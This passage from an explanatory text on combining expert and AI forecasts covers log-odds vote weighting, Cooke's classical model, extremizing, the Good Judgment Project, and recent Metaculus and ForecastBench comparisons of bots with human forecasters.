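Diversity among strong members is therefore useful, and including Grok 4 in the AI forecasting team described earlier is another example of its benefit. But the gains so far are small, and Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models also make the most similar mistakes. If that pattern holds, strong members who make different mistakes will be hard to find.

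Some shared errors also remain no matter who is in the group. The hardest questions in the Colombian test included some about a government resolution that the models had not been shown and one about a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for their training data. Another panel of models with the same gaps would have failed in the same way, but a single model given the documents might have answered correctly.

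## Deciding which expert to trust on which question

Choosing members who make different mistakes has brought only small gains so far. A pool can also improve by giving more weight to the people most likely to be right. For yes-or-no questions, an exact rule gives the weight each person should get, if they err independently and someone knows how accurate they are.

### The best weights for independent voters

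Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and a voter who is right with probability p says "yes". That vote is p / (1 − p) times as likely if the true answer is yes as it is if the true answer is no. When voters err independently, the ratios for all the "yes" votes multiply together, and each "no" vote divides the result by its own ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the more probable answer is the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where:

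weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. Under its assumptions, no other way of counting the votes gives the right answer more often.

| Voter is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 40% of the time | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A voter who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight because their "yes" is evidence for "no".

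In the earlier example of three specialists, the expert in the question's field has a weight of 2.20 and the two outsiders have 1.69 between them. The specialist always wins, so the weighted vote gives the same answers as routing and scores the same 90%. Adding a third outsider raises the outsiders' total to 2.54, which is enough to overrule the specialist when all three disagree. The weighted vote is then right with probability:

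0.9 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.910

The extra outsider has added one percentage point, but two more specialists from the same field would add much more. A majority vote of three people who are each right 90% of the time is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. One specialist would need the help of 15 independent outsiders to do as well. So within a single field, most of the gain comes from consulting several strong specialists.

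Those peers must also make their mistakes independently, and people with the same training often don't. If half of each specialist's mistakes are shared by all three, their vote is right only 94.2% of the time.

The harder requirement is knowing each person's accuracy. An expert who gets 18 out of 20 test questions right seems to deserve a weight of 2.20. But the 95% confidence interval for that expert's true accuracy runs from 68% to 99%, so the right weight could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.4. With a weight of 0.8, the expert should be overruled by two voters who are each right 70% of the time, while with a weight of 4.4 the expert should prevail over five such voters.

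### Cooke's classical model

Governments and companies often ask experts to estimate quantities, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for such questions at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. His method, which he called the classical model, weights experts by how well they do on a test. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

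The test consists of seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. General-knowledge questions would be easier to write, but Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, note that people's results on them don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

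For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The numbers therefore divide the possible values into four ranges, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The calibration score measures how well those probabilities match what happened. If N is the number of seed questions, q is the stated probability of a range and s is the share of true answers that fell in it, the analyst calculates:

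mismatch = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / q), summed over the four ranges

The calibration score is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were accurate would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst gets it from a standard statistical curve (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). Here are two invented experts who have each answered ten seed questions:

| | Below lowest number | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest number | Calibration score |
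|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B was 90% sure of a range each time, and the truth fell outside it on six questions out of ten.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score corrects for this by rewarding narrow ranges. It is the average over the seed questions of Σ q × ln(q / r), where r is the fraction of all plausible values that a range covers. For a quantity that could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, an expert who answers 100, 300 and 500 scores 0.58. One who answers 100, 200 and 300, halving the distance between the outer numbers, scores 1.19, about twice as much.

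An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. In practice, calibration matters far more because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Expert A's calibration score is over 450 times Expert B's, and B couldn't realistically narrow their ranges enough to make up for that.

Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the seed questions. Cooke proved that, over a large number of questions, experts can expect the most weight under this rule if they state what they really believe.

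The pooled forecast is a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions, not their best guesses. For the ground beef, the true figure was 200. The 48 middle estimates averaged 533, but the median of the averaged distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

### Does it work on new questions?

Cooke and Goossens compared three methods in 45 studies: weighting experts by performance, weighting them equally, and relying on the best individual expert. Performance weighting had the highest combined score in 27 studies. In another 15, it gave one expert all the weight, so it tied with the best individual. The best individual scored highest in two studies and equal weighting in one. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44 of the 45 studies.

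However, Cooke and Goossens scored all three methods on the same seed questions that had set the weights. As they pointed out themselves, any method does better on the data that shaped it. Researchers can seldom test the methods on the quantities a study is about, because they usually consult experts on things that nobody can measure.

Researchers have instead set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this first and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke (2017) used 33 newer and better-run studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20% and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined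 score in 26 of the 33 studies. By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

These wins came from narrower ranges. Performance weights were less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-out questions across the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A user who mainly wants to avoid surprises would therefore have little reason to switch from equal weights. There is also some evidence that performance weights give more accurate medians. Colson and Cooke cite a test on the older studies in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of held-out predictions.

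The advantage was also larger when the group included a well-calibrated expert. Cooke and colleagues found that the combined score of performance weights was typically 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise.

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring much benefit, because reliable measures of expertise are hard to construct. They thought that ten seed questions, a typical number, were too few. Williams, Wilson and Wilson estimate in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke replied to Bolger and Rowe in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform.

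Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) later used those data in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* to test whether experts differ only by luck. For each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to every seed question among the panel's members and repeated this 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should be higher than 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three studies, but it was higher in 20.

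Experts differ in skill, but a handful of seed questions may fail to identify the best ones. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

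Evidence from outside Cooke's group is less favourable to performance weights. *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a 2019 review by McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, cites older studies in which elaborate combination methods, including weighting by past performance, improved only marginally on equal weights. Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, Cooke's weights and a structured discussion while planning a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. All three beat the individual experts, and the discussion did best. The comparison used a single small panel, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

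### Seed questions with a common cause

The calibration score treats each seed question as a separate piece of evidence. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the answers to seed questions often share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rose unexpectedly around the world that year, the true answers would be near or above the top of every expert's ranges, and this one surprise could give a well-calibrated expert a terrible score.

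Correlated questions cause the same problem as correlated judges, and the remedy is similar. Calleo estimates how many independent questions the seed questions are equivalent to and calculates the score from that smaller number. In the political violence study, the 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. In two other studies, 18 were equivalent to about 13, and 20 to about 11. These estimates depend on assumptions about how the questions are related, and under other plausible assumptions the 21 questions could be equivalent to between 8 and 15.

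The correction raises experts' calibration scores. Among 453 experts in 45 published studies, 75% had a calibration score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. If every study were treated as having half as many seed questions, that share would fall to about 53%.

But Calleo found in simulations that correcting the weights did not make the pooled forecast more accurate. The original scores were too low for every expert, but the error was largest for the weaker experts. The cut-off mattered more, because it gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts. Forecasts made with the cut-off were at most about 6% better than forecasts with equal weights. Without it, the weight was spread over more people and the forecasts were 13% to 19% better than with equal weights.

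Calleo's argument also weakens the tests on held-out questions. If a surprise affected all the seed questions, an expert whose answers happened to fit it would do well both on the questions that set the weights and on those that tested them. A fairer test would keep related questions on the same side of the split.

### Weighting language models

In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied the idea to seven language models. Each model gave a probability for every option on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests that cover many academic and professional subjects. They set aside a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds.

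They based a model's weight in each subject on the average logarithm of the probability it had given to the right answers, not on Cooke's two scores. A model that typically gave the right answer a probability of 80% got twice the weight of one that typically gave it 40%. Because of the logarithm, a confident mistake lowered a model's weight far more than a hesitant one.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
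|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Majority vote | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| Equal averaging | 92.1% | 83.8% |
| One weight per model | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| A separate weight for each subject | 94.3% | 87.8% |

The subject weights clearly beat equal averaging, but they scored within a point of the best single model on both tests. On MMLU-Pro, the best model was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% for the subject weights. Equal averaging reduced that share just as much, so the drop probably came from averaging itself.

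Weighting models by subject could add little because the strongest models were strong in most subjects. To test the method on specialists, Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial ones, each highly accurate in biology, business or economics and unreliable elsewhere. With one weight per model, the group scored 89.4%, worse than the 92.6% from equal averaging. Weights based on each model's accuracy in the subject raised the score to 93.3%, and weights based on the logarithmic score raised it to 94.2%. Most of the improvement over a single weight per model therefore came from knowing which models were good at which subjects. The logarithmic score, a more refined measure of skill, added less than a point.

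### Averaging a few top performers

If a short test can't reliably identify the best expert, a natural compromise is to find a few good ones and average their judgments with equal weight. Mannes, Soll and Larrick called such a group a select crowd. In 2014 they proposed ranking judges by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and averaging the judgments of the top five. In simulations and on 90 existing sets of judgments, the select crowd was accurate in most settings, while averaging everyone and following one judge each did well in some settings and badly in others.

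The variance formula for correlated judges shows why. Suppose a panel has five good judges with a typical error of 10 and twenty weaker ones with a typical error of 20. All are unbiased, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.3.

| Who is consulted | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One good judge | 10.0 |
| All 25 judges | 10.3 |
| The five good judges | 6.6 |
| Three good judges and two weaker ones | 9.5 |

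The last row shows the result if the ranking is poor and two of the top five don't belong there. The select crowd still beats both a single good judge and the whole panel. Someone who picked one judge, with the same 60% chance of finding a good one, would have a typical error of 14.8.

The best group size is not always five. A smaller group may do better when the experts have long track records and differ greatly in skill, and if they are all equally good, there is no reason to leave anyone out.

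### The surprisingly popular answer

Past results don't help when a question is unlike any before it. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for finding the knowledgeable members of a crowd from a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

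Their best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. If 65% of a crowd says yes and 35% says no, the majority vote is wrong.

To see how the second question helps, suppose everyone starts out knowing two things. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would say yes. If it weren't, 65% would, because many would be fooled. Nobody is sure which case is real, and both seem equally likely at first. People who lean towards yes treat their own opinion as a sign that the first case is real, and on average they predict that 83% will say yes. People who lean towards no think the second case more likely and predict 69%. The average prediction over the whole crowd is:

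0.65 × 83% + 0.35 × 69% = 78%

Only 65% say yes. "No" gets 35% of the votes against a prediction of 22%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would say yes against an average prediction of 82%, and the rule would correctly pick yes. The predictions always fall between the vote shares in the two cases, so the true answer gets more votes than predicted.

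Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

The rule can recover knowledge that only a minority holds, which a simple vote count can't. It works best when the people who know the answer also know that others will get it wrong. For example, a heart specialist who recognises a common misconception about heart disease will expect to be outvoted, and that expectation helps to reveal the misconception. But if nobody in the group knows the answer, or if people have little idea what others think, their predictions of how others will answer aren't useful.

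### When nobody knows which field a question belongs to

Routing needs someone to match each question to a field. With the three specialists, suppose the matching is correct with probability m and otherwise sends the question to one of the two outsiders. The accuracy is then:

0.9m + 0.7(1 − m) = 0.7 + 0.2m

Matching every question to the right expert gives 90% accuracy. Random matching picks the right expert a third of the time and gives 76.7%, the same as asking any one of the three about everything. Matching beats the 86.8% accuracy of a simple majority vote only if it picks the right expert more than 84% of the time.

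The log-odds weights fail in the same way. If nobody can tell which field a question belongs to, an observer knows only each specialist's overall accuracy, which is 76.7% for all three. The three weights are then equal, so the weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote. If the two outsiders always make the same mistakes, that vote does worse than random matching.

Matching a question to an expert can be difficult because it may require knowing part of the answer. Chest pain, for example, might come from the heart, the lungs or the stomach, so choosing the right specialist already takes some diagnosis. Reputation doesn't solve this problem. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) cites criticism that weighting experts by their citations often leaves out people from industry and gives inaccurate results.

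Experts can do some of the work of matching themselves to questions. One version of Cooke's model calculates a separate information score for each question, so experts who give wide ranges on unfamiliar topics get less weight there. Colson and Cooke report that this version scored higher than fixed weights in 14 of 33 studies, although they measured this on the same questions that had set the weights. The method depends on experts recognising what they don't know. Three quarters of experts scored below 0.05 on calibration, so many evidently don't, even if dependence between the seed questions exaggerates the problem.

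Dividing knowledge into narrower fields makes it more valuable to match each question to the right expert, but it also leaves less evidence about who is good in each field. With five seed questions per subject, Zheng and Zhang's subject weights scored 85.9% on MMLU-Pro, below the 86.5% from using one weight per model. With fifty per subject, subject weights scored 87.4%, compared with 86.8% for one weight per model. Testing twenty subjects with fifty questions each would take a thousand questions, which is easy for a language model but far too many for most human experts.

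## Pooled forecasts and forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are one way around this shortage of test questions. Organisers ask thousands of people hundreds of questions about future events, and the answers are known within months. The results show how much different ways of pooling improve accuracy, and how people chosen for their forecasting record compare with specialists.

Most tournaments use some form of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

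Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the evidence supports a probability p and the forecaster states x, the expected score is:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term on the right comes from luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. When the evidence supports 80%, an honest forecaster says 80% and expects to score 0.16, while one who says 60% expects to score 0.20.

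### Why an average is too cautious

Averaging works well for guesses about an ox's weight, but averaged probabilities tend to be too cautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters must say how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each sees one flip, which lands heads.

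Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two forecasters each see one flip land heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so seeing heads doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, from even to 2 to 1. Each forecaster therefore gives a probability of 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3, because the second forecaster adds no evidence. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the pooled forecast should be 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so choosing the right pooled forecast requires knowing whether the forecasters share their evidence.

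No average of 2/3 and 2/3 can reach 4/5. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability further from the middle. The usual method works with log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p:

pooled log-odds = b + a × (average log-odds − b)

Here b is the log-odds of the base rate, which is how often such events happen, and a sets the amount of extremizing. If the forecasters all have the same evidence, a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. If N forecasters have independent evidence, a should be N. For two forecasters who both say 70% about an event with a base rate of 50%, the pooled forecast is 70% when a is 1, 78% when a is 1.5 and 84% when a is 2.

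An extremized forecast can be better than every forecast that went into it, whereas the result of a yes-or-no vote can't be better than the best individual vote on the same question. If the coin does have two heads, a forecast of 4/5 has a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for 2/3 (lower is better). If the coin is fair, 4/5 scores worse than 2/3, but after two independent heads there is only a one-in-five chance that the coin is fair.

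Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that the same problem affects any weighted average of different, well-calibrated forecasts: the average is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the base rate. They explain this by looking at how much forecasts vary from question to question. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing gives the base rate every time, while one who knows everything says 0% or 100%, so forecasts vary more when they draw on more information. A pooled forecast that used everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed member's forecasts, but averaging reduces variation because high and low forecasts partly cancel. The median has the same defect.

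How far to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the model that Satopää and colleagues propose, many small pieces of evidence point for or against an event, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters have each seen 30% of the evidence and both say 70%. The model then gives these pooled forecasts:

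| How much of their evidence is the same | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| All of it | 70% |
| Half of it | 77% |
| None of it | 92% |

The last figure is higher than the 84% from the log-odds formula because the two forecasters have together seen 60% of what decides the outcome, so less remains unknown.

### When extremizing backfires

Extremizing makes a forecast worse if the forecasters share more evidence than the analyst assumes. If both forecasters saw the same coin flip and the analyst still moves the pool to 4/5, the expected Brier score rises from 0.222 to 0.240. Teams that discuss their evidence before they forecast therefore need less extremizing than people who work alone.

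A common rule of thumb is to move a pooled forecast towards the nearer of 0% and 100%, but this can also move it in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar describe a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The rule would lower this forecast. But the forecasters have seen something that makes rain more likely than usual, so the pooled forecast should be above 30%. For two forecasters with independent evidence, the formula gives 42% with the correct base rate of 20%, but 16% with an assumed base rate of 50%.

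The theory also assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, but results from Cooke's seed questions suggest that many experts are overconfident. If events to which people give a 90% chance happen only 75% of the time, averaging partly corrects their overconfidence by making the forecast less extreme, and extremizing undoes that correction. Analysts often choose how much to extremize by testing what would have worked on past questions, but Satopää and colleagues warn that this risks overfitting the method to quirks of those questions.

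Pooling probabilities can leave out some of what the forecasters know. Suppose a treaty will survive only if two ministers vote the same way, and each is equally likely to vote for or against it. One forecaster has learned the first minister's vote and another has learned the second's. Each still gives the treaty a 50% chance. If they shared what they had learned, they would know whether the treaty will survive, but no formula can work that out from two forecasts of 50%. Satopää and colleagues therefore distinguish between the best forecast possible with all the evidence and the best one possible with only the stated probabilities. To make the first, the forecasters have to share their evidence.

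### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of these ideas was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project.

They recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests, so those who joined were educated and unusually interested, though few were specialists in the subjects of most questions. More than 2,000 took part in the first year.

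The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which taught them to start from base rates and to average several estimates. They also assigned some to work alone and others in online teams, whose members could share information and question each other's reasoning. After each year, they gave the most accurate 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and put them together in elite teams.

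Finally, statisticians pooled the forecasts. Their best methods favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the result.

According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The control group was also a crowd whose forecasts the organisers pooled. IARPA then dropped the other university groups.

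| Part of the method | What the researchers compared | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People who took the course and people who didn't | 6% to 11% |
| Teams | People in teams and people working alone | 23% |
| Elite teams | New superforecasters before and after joining one | 50% |

The training figure comes from a 2016 paper by Welton Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague, and the other two come from the book. The gains can't be added together because each is measured from a different starting point. The evidence is strongest for training and ordinary teams, because forecasters were assigned to them at random. It is weaker for elite teams, because superforecasters earned their places and joining also gave them abler colleagues, more information and a reputation to keep up.

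The book also ranks ways of combining people's judgments. Ordinary teams beat the crowd's average by about 10%. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, beat ordinary teams by about 20%. Teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

In the second year, only one volunteer, a retired computer programmer named Doug Lorch, beat the project's best pooled forecast, which was extremized. The pool therefore fell just short of the strong standard, which requires it to match the best individual. Lorch had finished near the top the year before, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that he would beat the pool.

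The forecasting site Metaculus seems to have a similar record. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that its community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. This simple pool has usually beaten all but a few individuals.

### Bias, information and noise

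In 2021, Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers used the tournament's data to study why some forecasters did better. They explained differences in accuracy by bias, noise and information. Bias and noise mean the same as in the shooting-arcade example, and information is how closely a person's forecasts rise and fall with what happens.

Noise and information both make forecasts vary from question to question, but only information makes them more accurate. Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the two. Across training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters, roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and the rest came about equally from less bias and more information. This was surprising because the researchers had designed the training to reduce bias.

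Averaging the forecasts of a large group also cancels most of its members' independent noise, so superforecasters' advantage over ordinary forecasters should be smaller between large groups than between individuals. The remaining advantage comes from smaller shared biases and better information, which adding more ordinary forecasters can't supply.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

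The most famous claim about the Good Judgment Project is that its superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information, but Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found that the study usually cited for this claim made a different comparison. The claim matters because, if true, it would mean that skilled generalists beat professionals who worked on such questions for a living.

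That study is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which covers 139 questions from the tournament's third year. It compares the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified site where analysts traded on the outcomes of events, with several ways of pooling forecasts from Good Judgment's volunteers.

| Good Judgment's forecast | How it was made | Compared with the analysts' market |
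|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Equal weight for each forecaster | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | Market price | About the same |
| Best algorithm | Recent forecasts, weighted by record and other traits, then extremized | About 35% better |

The algorithm's average daily Brier score was 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market. People cite this result in support of the 30% claim. But when both groups used a market, they did about equally well. Leech and Yagudin conclude that part of the gap probably came from the pooling method, and that pooling the analysts' forecasts in the same way might have closed some of it, but nobody has tested this.

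The comparison had other weaknesses. The researchers picked the algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. Good Judgment's survey forecasters, unlike the traders in either market, also worked under a scoring rule that rewarded them for overstating the chance of events that could happen at any time before a deadline.

Tim Oliver, a reader of the review, soon pointed out a larger problem: the winning algorithm used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the usual claim that superforecasters had beaten the analysts, citing a 2017 paper in which Mellers and colleagues themselves put the margin at about 30%. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, then confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin corrected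 their review and wrote that they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the analysts' market.

Oliver also noticed that the claim was older than the paper. The columnist David Ignatius had published it in November 2013, when the forecasting season that Goldstein studied was only a few months old. Another reader, Christian Ruhl, explained that someone had leaked early results to Ignatius. Much of the information about the analysts' market is still classified, so outsiders can't check those results.

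Oliver and Ruhl suggested further reasons for the gap. Good Judgment gave its volunteers $150 gift cards for a year's work. Analysts may trust secret information too much because it is secret. They could also trade on any question they liked, so a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa may have bet on the Russian rouble. The analysts were professionals, but nobody knows how often they traded on questions in their own specialty.

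Scoring analysts' routine reports doesn't solve the problem. These reports seldom state probabilities, so readers in one study had to infer them. The psychologist David Mandel noted that, across five readers, the scores of these inferred forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the readers' own forecasting skill. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. The study may therefore have measured the readers' skill as much as the analysts', although its authors disputed Mandel's criticism.

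### Generalists against matched specialists

Apart from the intelligence comparison, there is little evidence. Leech and Yagudin searched for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In several, the experts had aims other than accuracy, or there were too few of them to make a good pool. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of work by Tara Kirk Sell and colleagues compared a pool of forecasters with a pool of experts. The forecaster pool was about 3% more accurate.

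Evidence from Tetlock's earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), suggests that general expertise mattered a great deal for political forecasts, but that a precise match between the expert and the question added little. Many people cite the book as evidence that amateurs can match experts, but Leech found that the "dilettantes" who matched the specialists were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

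That may not hold in technical fields. Leech and Yagudin suspected that specialist knowledge would matter more in machine learning, where forecasters have to understand the technology to predict its progress, though they gave this only a 40% chance. In the forecasts that Todd scored, AI experts did better than superforecasters, which fits that suspicion, but they still expected too little progress.

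Nobody has shown that pooled generalists beat pooled matched specialists by much, or that they lose to them. A fair test would give generalists and specialists the same training, time and rewards, have the specialists answer questions in their own field, and pool both groups' forecasts by the same rule. Warren Hatch, the head of Good Judgment, replied to the review that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together. Ruhl proposed using tournaments to identify reliable experts, since a good forecasting record may be a better guide than a doctorate.

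### Ten professionals against ten bots

In the past two years, tournaments have also compared people with AI. Metaculus runs a series in which bots answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records and clear explanations.

The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the bots give an event 60%, the professionals give it 50%, and it happens, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 18.2 points. The bots' average of −0.26 points per question in summer 2026 means they gave the actual outcome about 0.3% less probability, on average, than the professionals did, such as 59.8% instead of 60%.

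| Round | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson calculates that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would appear by chance 93.5% of the time, but this doesn't prove that they were equal. In the spring round, which had 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better. The change between spring and summer could also easily have been chance, but the improvement since mid-2025 is too large to dismiss as chance.

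In the spring round, Wilson pooled both teams' forecasts by the same rules. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, it was the median for each option, rescaled to add up to 100%, and for numerical questions, an average of the members' whole distributions. Wilson weighted every member equally and didn't extremize the result. If the summer round kept these rules, neither team in the near tie had the weighting and extremizing that helped Good Judgment win IARPA's tournament.

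The teams did work differently. The professionals had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half. They didn't see the professionals' forecasts, or each other's during that time. Wilson chose the ten bots by their results on separate questions that the professionals didn't answer.

Individual rankings favour the professionals more than the team scores do. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer, when professionals took six of the top ten places. The two teams had almost equal scores both times. The bots may have gained more from pooling because the professionals had already taken in each other's views before Wilson pooled their forecasts.

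Adding bots helped only up to a point. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

A single bot's forecast often combines several forecasts, so a leaderboard that lists bots beside people sometimes compares one person's forecast with a pooled one. Each of Metaculus's own bots asks one language model for five forecasts and combines them. The best-placed bot with public code takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models, and its developer included Grok because Grok's errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

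### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to both people and bots. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup ranks each entrant separately, so the result did not come from pooling a team's forecasts, though an AI entrant may combine several models internally.

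*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI entrants already held first place and four more of the top ten places four weeks before this win. A year before that, de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, still regards such contests as closer to exhibitions than to strict tests. Winning one season against many entrants takes some luck as well as skill. The human entrants also have help, since top forecasters already use AI for research.

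ForecastBench sets a higher standard by comparing AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched this median. De Neufville explains that parity here means the results are statistically indistinguishable.

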